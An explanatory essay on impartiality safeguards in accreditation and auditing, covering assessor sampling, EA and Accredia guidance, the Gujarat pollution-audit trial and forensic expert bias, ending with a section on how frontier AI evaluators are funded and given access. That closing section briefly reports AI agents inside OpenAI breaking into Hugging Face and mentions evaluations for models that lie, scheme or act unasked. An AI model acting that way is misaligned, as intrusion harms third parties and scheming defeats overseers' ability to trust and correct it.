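At a certification body, the assessor can also pick a piece of advice from the impartiality committee's minutes and check how management responded to it. The minutes show who attended and what they discussed, but they don't cover questions that nobody raised.

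### Interviews, job files and witnessed inspections

Assessors can use interviews to test whether people follow the documents. An assessor might ask an inspector and the sales manager separately what happens when an important client disputes a failed inspection. If the inspector describes a call from the sales manager that the procedure does not mention, the assessor can investigate it.

ILAC recommends that inspection bodies record perceived as well as explicit risks to impartiality, including threats and inducements aimed at staff, and give everyone a way to add to the record. If 20 inspectors have added nothing to the record in five years, they may have had no trouble, or they may have been afraid to report it. Interviews help the assessor tell which is true, although staff may be just as afraid to talk to the assessor, since in a laboratory with 12 employees management can often guess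 who talked.

Assessors can use job files to see how a result changed. NATA requires inspection records to include customers' verbal instructions, the inspector's original observations and any discussions with the customer that were relevant to preparing the report. Corrections must leave the original data intact and be traceable to a date and a person. NATA normally requires bodies to keep these records for at least four years. An assessor can therefore see, for example, that a finding changed from "brake worn" to "brake acceptable" after a phone call with the customer, but only if someone noted the call in the file.

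Assessors read only a sample of the files, so their choice of sample matters a great deal. Suppose the materials laboratory issues 2,000 reports a year and slants 20 of them, all for its largest client. Suppose also that each slanted report leaves a trace that the assessor would recognise. If a fraction p of the files contains such a trace and the assessor reads n files chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

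P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the year's reports are slanted, an assessor who samples 15 files from the whole year has about a 14% chance of picking at least one slanted report. If the assessor samples only the large client's 800 reports, the slanted share rises to 2.5% and the chance to about 32%. If 50 of those reports followed a retest and all 20 slanted ones are among them, 15 files from that group would almost certainly include one.

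The laboratory's own risk analysis is the most convenient guide to these 50 files, because it should name the client and explain how the client could influence a result. If the laboratory has overlooked the risk, the assessor may never think to look for it. A body that analyses its risks honestly therefore makes its lapses easier to find than one that analyses them poorly.

Witnessing means watching staff do the work. It is mainly a check on competence, and ILAC counts satisfactory witnessing as one piece of evidence that an inspector still performs well. It can also reveal pressure, for example if the assessor notices that an inspector has 20 minutes for a lift that needs an hour, or lets the maintenance contractor decide which parts to open. But an inspector who normally ignores worn brakes is unlikely to do so while an assessor is watching.

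### From finding to decision

Assessors record a nonconformity when they conclude that a body does not meet a requirement. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2012-Inspection Body Working Document* (2016), a checklist for assessors, tells them to note both deficiencies and evidence of compliance, with references to procedures, dates and specific observations. This makes it harder for an assessor to mark impartiality as satisfactory after only reading a policy.

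The checklist also forbids assessors to recommend specific solutions, because doing so would be a conflict of interest. An assessor who designed the new bonus scheme would have to judge it at the next visit, which is the same self-review that ISO/IEC 17065 prevents by barring consultancy. The body may therefore need several attempts to find an acceptable correction.

If an inspection body has spent two years paying its inspectors a bonus for passing lifts, the inspections from that period may still need review after the bonus ends. Clause 6.2.10 of ISO/IEC 17020:2026, which NATA reproduces, requires the body to examine how defective equipment affected previous inspections. The impartiality clauses that NATA quotes contain no equivalent requirement for an inspector with a conflict of interest. An assessor who wants the body to reopen old inspections because of such a conflict would probably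 have to rely on the general requirements for corrective action.

EA, the association of European accreditation bodies, explains that people other than the assessors must decide whether to grant accreditation. These people were not at the interviews, so an assessor's suspicion will have little influence on their decision unless the assessor supports it with evidence.

An accreditation body has reasons to please or displease the bodies it assesses. EU law limits each member state to one national accreditation body and bars these bodies from competing with one another. EA says these rules prevent laboratories, inspectors and certifiers from shopping around for accreditation. In the United States, ANAB, IAS and PJLA all accredit inspection bodies, so an inspection body that dislikes a strict assessor can apply to a different accreditation body.

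### EA's answer on missed risks

Assessors and laboratories may disagree about whether a relationship is a risk at all. EA's *Question on impartiality* asks whether, in such cases, an accreditation body applying clauses 4.1.4 and 4.1.5 of ISO/IEC 17025 should check only that the laboratory's risk management exists and works, or also judge the outcome. It also asks whether the body may declare certain relationships unacceptable in general.

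EA answers that the assessor should evaluate whether the laboratory complies with clause 4.1.4, not judge the method it uses to assess its risks. This follows a similar answer on general risk management that EA's members agreed on in September 2020. For a finding, EA requires both that the laboratory missed a risk, or failed to assess or review it properly, and that there is "a proof that it affects the impartiality".

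Under the part about method, an assessor may not insist on a scale from 1 to 5 or object because a laboratory uses a page of minutes instead of a register. The part about proof is less straightforward, because EA does not explain what the proof must show.

On a strict reading, the assessor needs evidence that the tie has distorted the laboratory's work. This protects laboratories from an assessor's hunches. Almost every laboratory has ties to its customers, especially in a small town or a specialised trade, and two assessors could disagree widely about which ones matter. EA repeats the point in clause 4.1.4 that relationships do not necessarily create a risk.

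But clause 4.1.4 is meant to prevent bias, and the strict reading delays action until bias has occurred and left evidence. It also gives laboratories a reason not to look for risks. If the materials laboratory lists its analyst's marriage as a risk and does nothing about it, the laboratory breaches clause 4.1.5, because it cannot demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises the risk. The assessor has to prove that the marriage caused bias only if the laboratory never lists it.

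Under a milder reading, the assessor must prove that the relationship could realistically affect a result and that no safeguard prevents this. In the marriage example, the assessor would show that the analyst tests welds from the spouse's company, can enter a false reading and works without supervision. This interpretation fits the standard's definition of impartiality better, since an unresolved conflict of interest counts against a laboratory even if every result so far has been correct. EA's wording allows it, though a cautious assessor may still wait for stronger evidence.

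A laboratory that has done no risk analysis has not done what clause 4.1.4 requires, so neither reading should excuse it. The assessor can say so without proving that any particular tie caused harm.

### Two invented findings

Suppose the materials laboratory had a risk analysis that omitted both its largest client and the marriage. An assessor compares the files on specimens that failed their first test and writes:

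> Clause 4.1.4: The laboratory has not identified its dependence on a client that provides 40% of its revenue as a risk to its impartiality. In the past year it retested all ten of this client's failed specimens without recording a technical reason. In seven cases it reported only the later pass. It retested two of the 14 failed specimens from other clients, and each time it recorded a reason and reported both the original and retest results.

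This finding would hold on either reading. The laboratory might reply that pressure-vessel welds are difficult to prepare and often need a second test. That could explain some of the retests, but not why seven reports left out the first result. The comparison with other clients proves what would otherwise be only a suspicion about money.

The assessor then learns about the marriage over lunch and writes a second finding:

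> Clause 4.1.4: The laboratory has not identified the marriage between an analyst and an engineer at its largest client as a risk to its impartiality. The analyst tested 60 of that client's specimens in the past year.

This finding would fail as written because it establishes the tie and the amount of work, but no effect on impartiality. The worksheets are complete, and the analyst reported three failures in 60 tests, the same rate as colleagues. These records do not clear the analyst, since one hidden failure would not be noticeable in such small numbers. But the assessor has to prove an effect on impartiality, and the files contain no proof of one.

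The assessor could strengthen the finding in two ways. On the milder interpretation, it might be enough to show that the analyst works alone and could enter a false reading. It is safer to ask how the laboratory finds out about its employees' relationships. If nobody has ever asked them, the laboratory cannot be identifying the risks that arise from those relationships, as clause 4.1.4 requires. Because that finding concerns a gap in the risk analysis, it does not depend on whether the analyst has ever favoured the client.

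If the laboratory does ask everyone each year and the analyst did not disclose the marriage, this finding fails too. The laboratory would still have to deal with the marriage now that it knows.

### Accredia's list of conflicts

EA does not directly say whether an accreditation body may call a relationship unacceptable in general, but Accredia does so in its recommendations. Accredia (2016) published a table of conflicts for bodies that certify management systems, and suggested using it to prepare a risk analysis or as a checklist for internal or external audits. Accredia's *Technical circular DC N° 48/2021* (2021) extended the approach to inspection bodies, product certifiers and certifiers of persons. Accredia approved the recommendations for inspection bodies in November 2021 and has applied them since 1 June 2022. Revised recommendations for product certifiers (Accredia, 2022) took effect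 on the same day.

The laboratory recommendations followed in September 2022. Besides its verdict on each of the 40 situations, Accredia names the relevant clause, the type of conflict and what the assessor should check. These are some of the criteria:

| Situation | What the assessor checks | Accredia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Management has made no formal commitment to impartiality and does not review the risks | Policies, identified risks and management review | Not acceptable |
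| An owner of the laboratory performs tests or issues reports | Company records, job descriptions and handling of samples | Acceptable with a risk assessment and controls such as supervision or automation |
| One person performs a test and issues the report | Job descriptions, handling of samples and data controls | Acceptable with adequate controls |
| A part-time tester also takes samples independently and brings them to the laboratory | Part-time contracts and handling of samples | Acceptable with adequate sample procedures, but not under the construction products regulation |
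| One person in a company's calibration centre runs production control, calibrates the instruments and issues the certificates | Organisation chart and job descriptions | Not acceptable |
| The same technician repairs and calibrates an instrument | Organisation chart, job descriptions and instrument procedures | Acceptable with a risk assessment and adequate procedures |
| The laboratory adjusts an instrument but does not report the results from before and after | Contracts | Not acceptable |
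| A calibration laboratory uses its data to advise when the calibration expires | Contracts | Not acceptable |

The conflict in the last row is easy to overlook. A laboratory that tells its customer to recalibrate every six months instead of every 12 doubles the calibration work it gets from that customer. Accredia lets the laboratory manage the customer's instruments under a contract, but the customer must take responsibility for setting the interval.

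For a laboratory with a few large customers, Accredia tells assessors to check the laboratory's procedures and how it manages customers, including timelines. An assessor can, for example, compare how long large and small customers wait for their reports. None of the 40 entries in the list mentions interviewing staff or watching a test, and none deals with staff bonuses, so an assessor who used only this list could miss the materials laboratory's retention bonus.

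Accredia's approach makes decisions more predictable. A laboratory can find out before the visit that its manager is not allowed to report to the production manager, and two assessors should reach the same conclusion about it. Accredia also has an entry on testers who know the sample's owner, and the analyst's marriage is a similar case. If the laboratory left the marriage out of its risk analysis, an Italian assessor could therefore probably object without proof of a slanted result.

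This seems to conflict with EA's answer, but the clauses resolve some of the conflict. EA's requirement of proof concerns risks that a laboratory has missed or badly assessed. Clause 4.1.1 separately requires a laboratory to structure and manage its work to safeguard impartiality, and an assessor can judge a reporting line under that clause without finding a biased result. However, Accredia links its ban on reporting to the production manager to clause 6.2.1, which requires personnel to act impartially. That is a weaker basis, because a reporting line does not show how anyone has acted.

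The list also leaves the assessor to decide whether the risk analysis that Accredia so often demands is good enough, which is much of the hard work. EA's answer is most restrictive on this question.

### ILAC P15 and the 2026 edition

EA's answer on laboratories requires the assessor to provide the proof, whereas ILAC's P15 puts more of the burden on the inspection body. P15's "shall" provisions are mandatory. Its "should" provisions are recognised ways to meet the standard, and a body that does something else can be accredited only if it shows that its solution is equivalent or better. An inspection body that keeps no record of threats to its inspectors would therefore have to explain how it manages without one.

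P15 also defines "on an ongoing basis" to mean that the body must identify a risk whenever something happens that might affect its impartiality. If the lift inspector's fund bought a second lift maker in March and the inspector waited until its December review to consider the purchase, an assessor could object to the delay. P15 includes an optional format for the risk analysis.

ILAC tells accreditation bodies not to add to or subtract from the requirements of ISO/IEC 17020. This limits how far they can turn guidance into new bans, although inspection schemes may set additional requirements. EA has nevertheless named particular risks for inspection bodies to consider. In an answer about a state enterprise that can impose fines after its inspections, EA says the enterprise has to take this power into account, even without proof that it has invented a violation.

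ILAC (2020) issued the current P15 in May 2020, revising it after workshops, requests to CASCO for clarification and experience with the previous version. It moved the examples to online questions and answers. Valerio (2026), a technical officer at Accredia, says in the presentation *La nuova revisione della norma ISO/IEC 17020* that P15 will remain a companion to the standard's 2012 edition until the transition ends in March 2029.

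UKAS's *Technical Bulletin ISO IEC 17020 2026 transition* (2026) lets inspection bodies choose to be assessed against either edition of ISO/IEC 17020 from September 2026 until the end of 2027, and makes the new edition mandatory for assessments from January 2028. In 2027, a UKAS assessor could therefore apply P15 to one lift inspector but not to its competitor, because P15 does not cover the new edition.

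The difference should be smaller than it sounds, because the new edition includes some of P15's guidance, such as its broad reading of the items that a Type A body must avoid. Valerio reports that a note in the final draft defines "similar competitive items" as items that are similar in price, quality and other technical specifications, and competitive in relation to the market. An assessor deciding whether escalators compete with lifts can at least start by asking whether the same buyers choose between them. Valerio also counts consultancy on the items as a barred activity, as ILAC did.

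The new edition adds sponsorship to a note listing examples of activities that could threaten impartiality. If a lift maker pays for an inspection body's annual conference and the body leaves this out of its risk analysis, the assessor can now cite the note when asking why. The note does not make sponsorship a breach, so the assessor still has to consider what the lift maker might expect in return.

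## What findings and experiments show about these safeguards

Accreditation bodies mostly publish lists of common findings without counts. Publishing the number of nonconformities under each clause could show how often their assessors catch a failure of impartiality. Two experiments give better evidence because they compared checkers' results with something other than the checkers' own files.

### Published nonconformities

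The most useful figures come from forensic laboratories. ANAB recorded 548 nonconformities in 543 assessments of forensic testing and calibration in 2025, according to ANSI's *Top Forensic Lab Nonconformities and How to Avoid Them*. Laboratories most often broke the requirement to monitor their own performance and that of their staff. Other requirements they often broke cover reports, technical records, competency tests and use of ANAB's accreditation symbol. None of the 11 requirements in the top ten (two are tied) comes from clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025, which covers impartiality.

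ANSI gives no count for each requirement, so the share of findings that concerned impartiality is unknown, and the ranking sets only a loose upper limit. If ANAB counts the five parts of clause 4.1 separately and each just missed the list, together they could account for as many as 170 of the 548 findings, or 31%. A share that high is implausible because 16 requirements would need almost equal counts, but the list is consistent with a share of either 1% or 10%.

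Two other sources on ISO/IEC 17025 report nonconformities but don't give a share for impartiality. Ideagen, a software vendor, reports in its article *The top five most common ISO/IEC 17025:2017 non-conformances* that A2LA found around 21% of nonconformities concern section 6.6, on products and services from outside suppliers. In *Impact of ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory accreditation in sub-Saharan Africa*, Okezue, Adeyeye and colleagues followed one medicine testing laboratory, where audits of 25 clauses found 93 nonconformities in 2013, 7 in 2017 and 14 in 2018.

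IAS (2025) lists the authorisation and monitoring of inspectors first among the most frequent findings at inspection bodies. Counts for ISO/IEC 17065 are even harder to find. The nearest comparison is with bodies that certify people under ISO/IEC 17024. IAS (2026) finds that their nonconformities cluster around several core elements, including the validity of examinations and the governance of certification schemes.

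A training exercise for IAS assessors illustrates what a finding on impartiality can look like (IAS, 2021). In the exercise, a management system certifier's impartiality committee last met 18 months ago, and no procedure sets how often it should meet. The certifier considers frequent meetings unnecessary because its general manager reviews certification decisions every year. A trainee can spot the problem from the minutes and procedures without knowing whether any certificate was wrong.

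### Why a low share is hard to interpret

Even a reliable low figure could mean that accredited bodies have few problems with impartiality. They know an assessor is coming, and they have to remove the most obvious conflicts, such as a laboratory manager who also runs production, before they can get accreditation.

It could also mean that assessors rarely see the problems. A nonconformity needs evidence, and under EA's answer on missed risks, the assessor may even need proof that a tie affects impartiality. Assessors can also record a real impartiality problem under another clause. If an assessor noticed that the materials laboratory had left failed tests out of seven reports, they could cite a clause on reporting, and the case would not appear in a count of findings under clause 4.1.

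Inspection bodies may use NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Assessment Worksheet* (2026) to prepare for an assessment. Beside the clause on commercial and financial pressure, the worksheet has one column for a reference to the body's own system and another for comments. A body can truthfully cite its impartiality policy in the first column even if it skews its results for a large client.

To choose between the two explanations, somebody has to examine the same objects again and compare the results.

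### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

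This system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and limited it to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Audit prices supported their view. Plants in the trial's control group reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

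The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
- a central pool paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small margin;
- engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again, unannounced, for a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
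- in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

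| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits compared with re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average difference between audit and re-check, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

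Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, whereas the re-checks put 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just inside the limit, where a regulator reading one report at a time would have no reason to question them.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors might have volunteered for the better-paid work, but 15 of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. Comparing each firm with itself, Duflo and colleagues found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. (The same comparison for the average size of the error points the same way but is too imprecise to be conclusive.)

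Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

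Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They followed the auditors for only two years and point out that re-checkers and auditors might start to collude in the longer run.

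### Which safeguard would have changed the auditors' incentive

If every audit firm in Gujarat had been accredited to ISO/IEC 17020, the false readings would have breached the ban on letting commercial pressure compromise impartiality, but an assessor would have had trouble proving it from the impartiality documents. The 24,000-rupee fee would have been a better clue, because an assessor who compared it with the cost of sampling could have asked for the laboratory's analyses and found that some did not exist. The assessor would then probably have filed the finding under the clauses on records or inspection methods, and the statistics would again have shown no problem with impartiality.

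A simple inequality helps to compare the safeguards. An auditor who thinks only about money will file a false report if

G > q × L

where G is the gain from the false report, including repeat business and any sampling costs saved, q is the chance that someone detects it and acts, and L is the loss that follows.

| Measure | Effect on the gain G | Effect on the chance of detection q |
|---|---|---|
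| Risk register | None by itself | None by itself |
| Impartiality committee | None | Small, unless members see results for many clients |
| Type A status | Removes gains from owning, making or servicing the item, but not from keeping a client | None |
| Random assignment and a flat fee from a central pool | Large reduction | None |
| Unannounced re-checks | None | Large increase |

In a risk register, each firm would have listed a risk such as "clients choose and pay us" and scored it itself, despite benefiting from the arrangement. That entry could still have led to a useful treatment, such as re-checking some of a colleague's readings, but if only one firm had done this, it would have lost clients to the others.

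An impartiality committee might have done better if it had seen the readings from hundreds of plants together, because the cluster just under the limit is obvious in a chart. But its members would have had to know to ask for a chart, and a plant owner on the committee would have had little reason to request one.

Type A status would have made the least difference. A firm that only audits plants and has no stake in them could qualify even while selling favourable reports. EA took a similarly narrow view of Type A in 2014, when it saw no obstacle to granting that status to the state inspection body that can impose fines.

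### Forensic experts who believed they had a side

The inequality assumes that the checker knows the report is false. An experiment on forensic experts suggests that people can lean towards a client without any such calculation. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files, leading some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

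The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes how researchers offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent predators, in exchange for paid consultation. Each expert who took part in the consultation scored four real cases with two standard risk assessment instruments.

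Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they worked for the defence. The difference between the groups reached 0.85 standard deviations. If scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Murrie and colleagues attribute the effect to only some of the experts, so others may have scored the files without bias.

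Big Think describes the result as bias where money was not explicitly involved, and contrasts it with American forensic laboratories that are paid for conclusions leading to guilty verdicts. The contrast is useful but slightly overstated, because the experts in the experiment were also paid, although their pay did not depend on their scores as far as the published summary shows. The hope of future work from the same side may still have influenced them, and the experiment does not separate that hope from loyalty.

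The bias was much greater on the more subjective of the two instruments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. This matters for inspection, which A2LA notes often ends in a pass or fail without a measured value. UVA Health reports that Murrie compared his findings with evidence of bias in DNA and fingerprint analysis, so laboratories may be susceptible too.

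If these experts had belonged to an accredited inspection body, the clause most likely to help would have been the duty to identify threats from the body's relationships. Their position closely fits the advocacy threat in ISO's 2005 drafting template, in which a body takes sides in a customer's dispute. A risk register could have helped, because a body that has identified this threat can hide from its experts which side hired them. Accredia accepts a similar control when it lets laboratories conceal from technicians whose sample they are testing. However, someone would have had to suspect the bias to put it in the register, and an expert who feels objective will sincerely declare no conflict.

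The other safeguards would have helped less in this case. Type A requirements would not have excluded the experts, who had no tie to the offenders beyond the assignment. A second reviewer would have helped only if they did not know who the client was. An impartiality committee could have noticed the pattern by comparing scores for the two sides, but a body working for the prosecution ordinarily has no defence scores for the same cases.

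### Client payment as a source of bias

The two experiments are strong evidence that a checker's relationship with the client can change results, but weaker evidence that payment is the cause. In Gujarat, the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and whether anyone rechecked the work, all at the same time. Murrie and colleagues paid all their participants and varied only the apparent client.

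The power to choose the auditor probably matters more than the payment itself. A plant has little leverage over an auditor it must pay a fixed fee and cannot replace, but a plant that can reject auditors until it finds a lenient one can influence the audit even if it pays nothing. This fits Duflo and colleagues' explanation of the old system, in which a reputation for leniency attracted clients.

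They also cite research on credit ratings that points to repeat business. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Swedish car inspection offers a test closer to ISO/IEC 17020. Swedish law requires inspection companies to be accredited and forbids them to do any other business, so they cannot profit from repairs. Across 22.5 million tests between July 2010 and August 2015, stations with more competitors nearby still passed a larger share of cars, even after allowing for lasting differences between stations. These stations may have been more lenient because drivers could easily go elsewhere, or stations with little competition may have been too strict because they earn a fee for re-inspecting cars that fail. The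 pass rate alone does not show which stations were right.

There are serious arguments for letting clients pay. Checkers known for accuracy may be able to charge more, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat. A central pool needs someone to set the fee, and if the fee were below the cost of the work, auditors would again report without taking samples. Random assignment also wastes what a checker has learned when understanding a client takes months, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing. In Gujarat, though, they put the cost at about $1,300 per plant, well below their tentative estimate of $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

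### What accreditation adds

Defenders of the ISO system can fairly object that Gujarat's auditors were not accredited laboratories or inspection bodies under regular assessment. The regulator had little faith in their reports and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Accreditation adds checks on competence, repeated outside assessment, and the threat of losing a status that clients want.

The evidence is strongest for competence. In the study by Okezue and colleagues, a medicine testing laboratory's nonconformities fell by 92% between 2013 and 2017, and after a rise in 2018 they were still 85% below the 2013 level. The study covered only one laboratory and had no comparison group. Nonconformities also measure how well a laboratory meets the standard, and a laboratory could reduce them just as much without becoming harder for a client to influence.

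The Gujarat trial gives the defenders some support on re-examination. When the colleges began to re-check plants under the old rules, auditors whose clients had recently been re-checked reported more accurately, even though those clients still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative and expect re-checks alone to have a weak effect while plants can shop for a lenient auditor.

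An accreditation assessment also checks much less than the colleges' re-checks did. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings at different plants has about an 89% chance of having at least one measured again. An assessor who picks 15 files at random from 2,000 has about a 7% chance of picking at least one of ten false ones, and would then have to recognise it from the paperwork. Even an assessor who chooses the files well is reading the body's own record of the object, whereas the colleges measured the object again.

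Losing status is a large L in the inequality, but it deters nobody if q is close to zero. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certification, yet under the old rules they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Accreditation bodies could raise q without changing who pays by sending a second inspector, unannounced, to examine a few lifts within days of the first inspection.

Regulators can also look for patterns across competing bodies. The Swedish Transport Agency's *Market supervision of the vehicle inspection market* describes a team of six officials who visit stations, carry out spot tests and compare inspection bodies' results in a database. A station that passes far more cars than others with similar customers stands out in the database, even if its impartiality policy has no flaws.

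## How frontier AI evaluators are paid, housed and given access

In Gujarat, the polluting plants chose and paid their auditors. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also choose their evaluators. Some of the best-known evaluators refuse payment from developers but accept free use of the models, desks in the developers' offices and confidential information.

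An evaluator usually gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some tests measure what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Some evaluators also examine the company's safety procedures.

Outside evaluation drew much more attention after July 2026, when AI agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC (2026). Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes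 outside evaluation. By late November both had agreements with evaluators, on quite different terms.

### Developers' own teams

Most evaluation starts with the developer's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, describes two stages. An internal team first checks whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the team judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for training or release to go ahead.

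The company chooses these people, pays them and decides which of their results to publish. This makes them dependent on the company, but they know its systems well. The Forum considers outside assessments a complement to internal ones, not a replacement, and lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them.

The Forum describes three kinds of work that outsiders can do: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The third is close to ordinary contracting. The Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity in busy periods.

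### Single tests before a release

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some stage of its training. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, a research organisation that studies whether models scheme against their developers, has done such late testing itself, and its *Scheming research* lists a test of a near-final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from the same day, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment.

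Evaluators often have little time. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that developers often give 10 to 14 days' notice of a test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days with the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

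Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that this happens because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that objects to the terms can refuse the work, but the developer can still release the model.

The developer also has a large say in what becomes public. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that anyone who independently evaluates a released model may publish without asking, but that results of pre-release tests fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also has the final say on what goes into its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

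Anthropic gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) somewhat better terms for a test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR worked without pay, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

METR is a nonprofit, but some evaluators are businesses, such as Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. A developer that hires a commercial evaluator for a test pays it a fee. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for government licensing of evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on the large laboratories for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

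### Government institutes

OpenAI also works with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (both since renamed). Its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* groups them with METR and Apollo as outside assessors who add a layer of validation for key risks. The institutes are government bodies, so their staff do not depend on a developer for their salaries.

The institutes do depend on developers for access to unreleased models. OpenAI told the OECD that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides what to report. Its submission does not specify what the institutes may publish themselves. Government testers may have an advantage in classified work, where the Frontier Model Forum says developers may lack the necessary data.

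### METR's money and its ties to developers

METR appears in more of these arrangements than anyone else. Its *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its work with developers, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and bill model use, so METR gets for free what other customers pay for.

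In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million. The figures are not quite comparable, because commitments may be paid over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than it did. It still has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

METR also took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, it told CNBC. Two of its employees wrote the report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that OpenAI first allowed them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. That is at most 18 working days between the three of them. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described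 as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The free computing power still gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy, under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the potential for bias.

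Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

It is harder to establish whether anyone at METR, or any of its funders, owns part of a developer. METR says that, apart from the free computing, it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. This rules out donations from Anthropic staff, some of whom may own valuable shares, but not from an outside investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. As worded, this condition does not cover evaluators' donors, and it would not stop someone who owns OpenAI shares from assessing Anthropic.

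According to the French technology site Clubic, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. They point to Anthropic's links with the AI safety movement, from which METR emerged. METR replies that it takes no funding from the large laboratories, but acknowledges that it gets free access to their models.

### From reviewing Anthropic's reports to working in its offices

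Before it moved in, METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave it a version of one report with five passages removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR therefore saw more than the public did, but most of what it saw was what Anthropic had chosen to write down.

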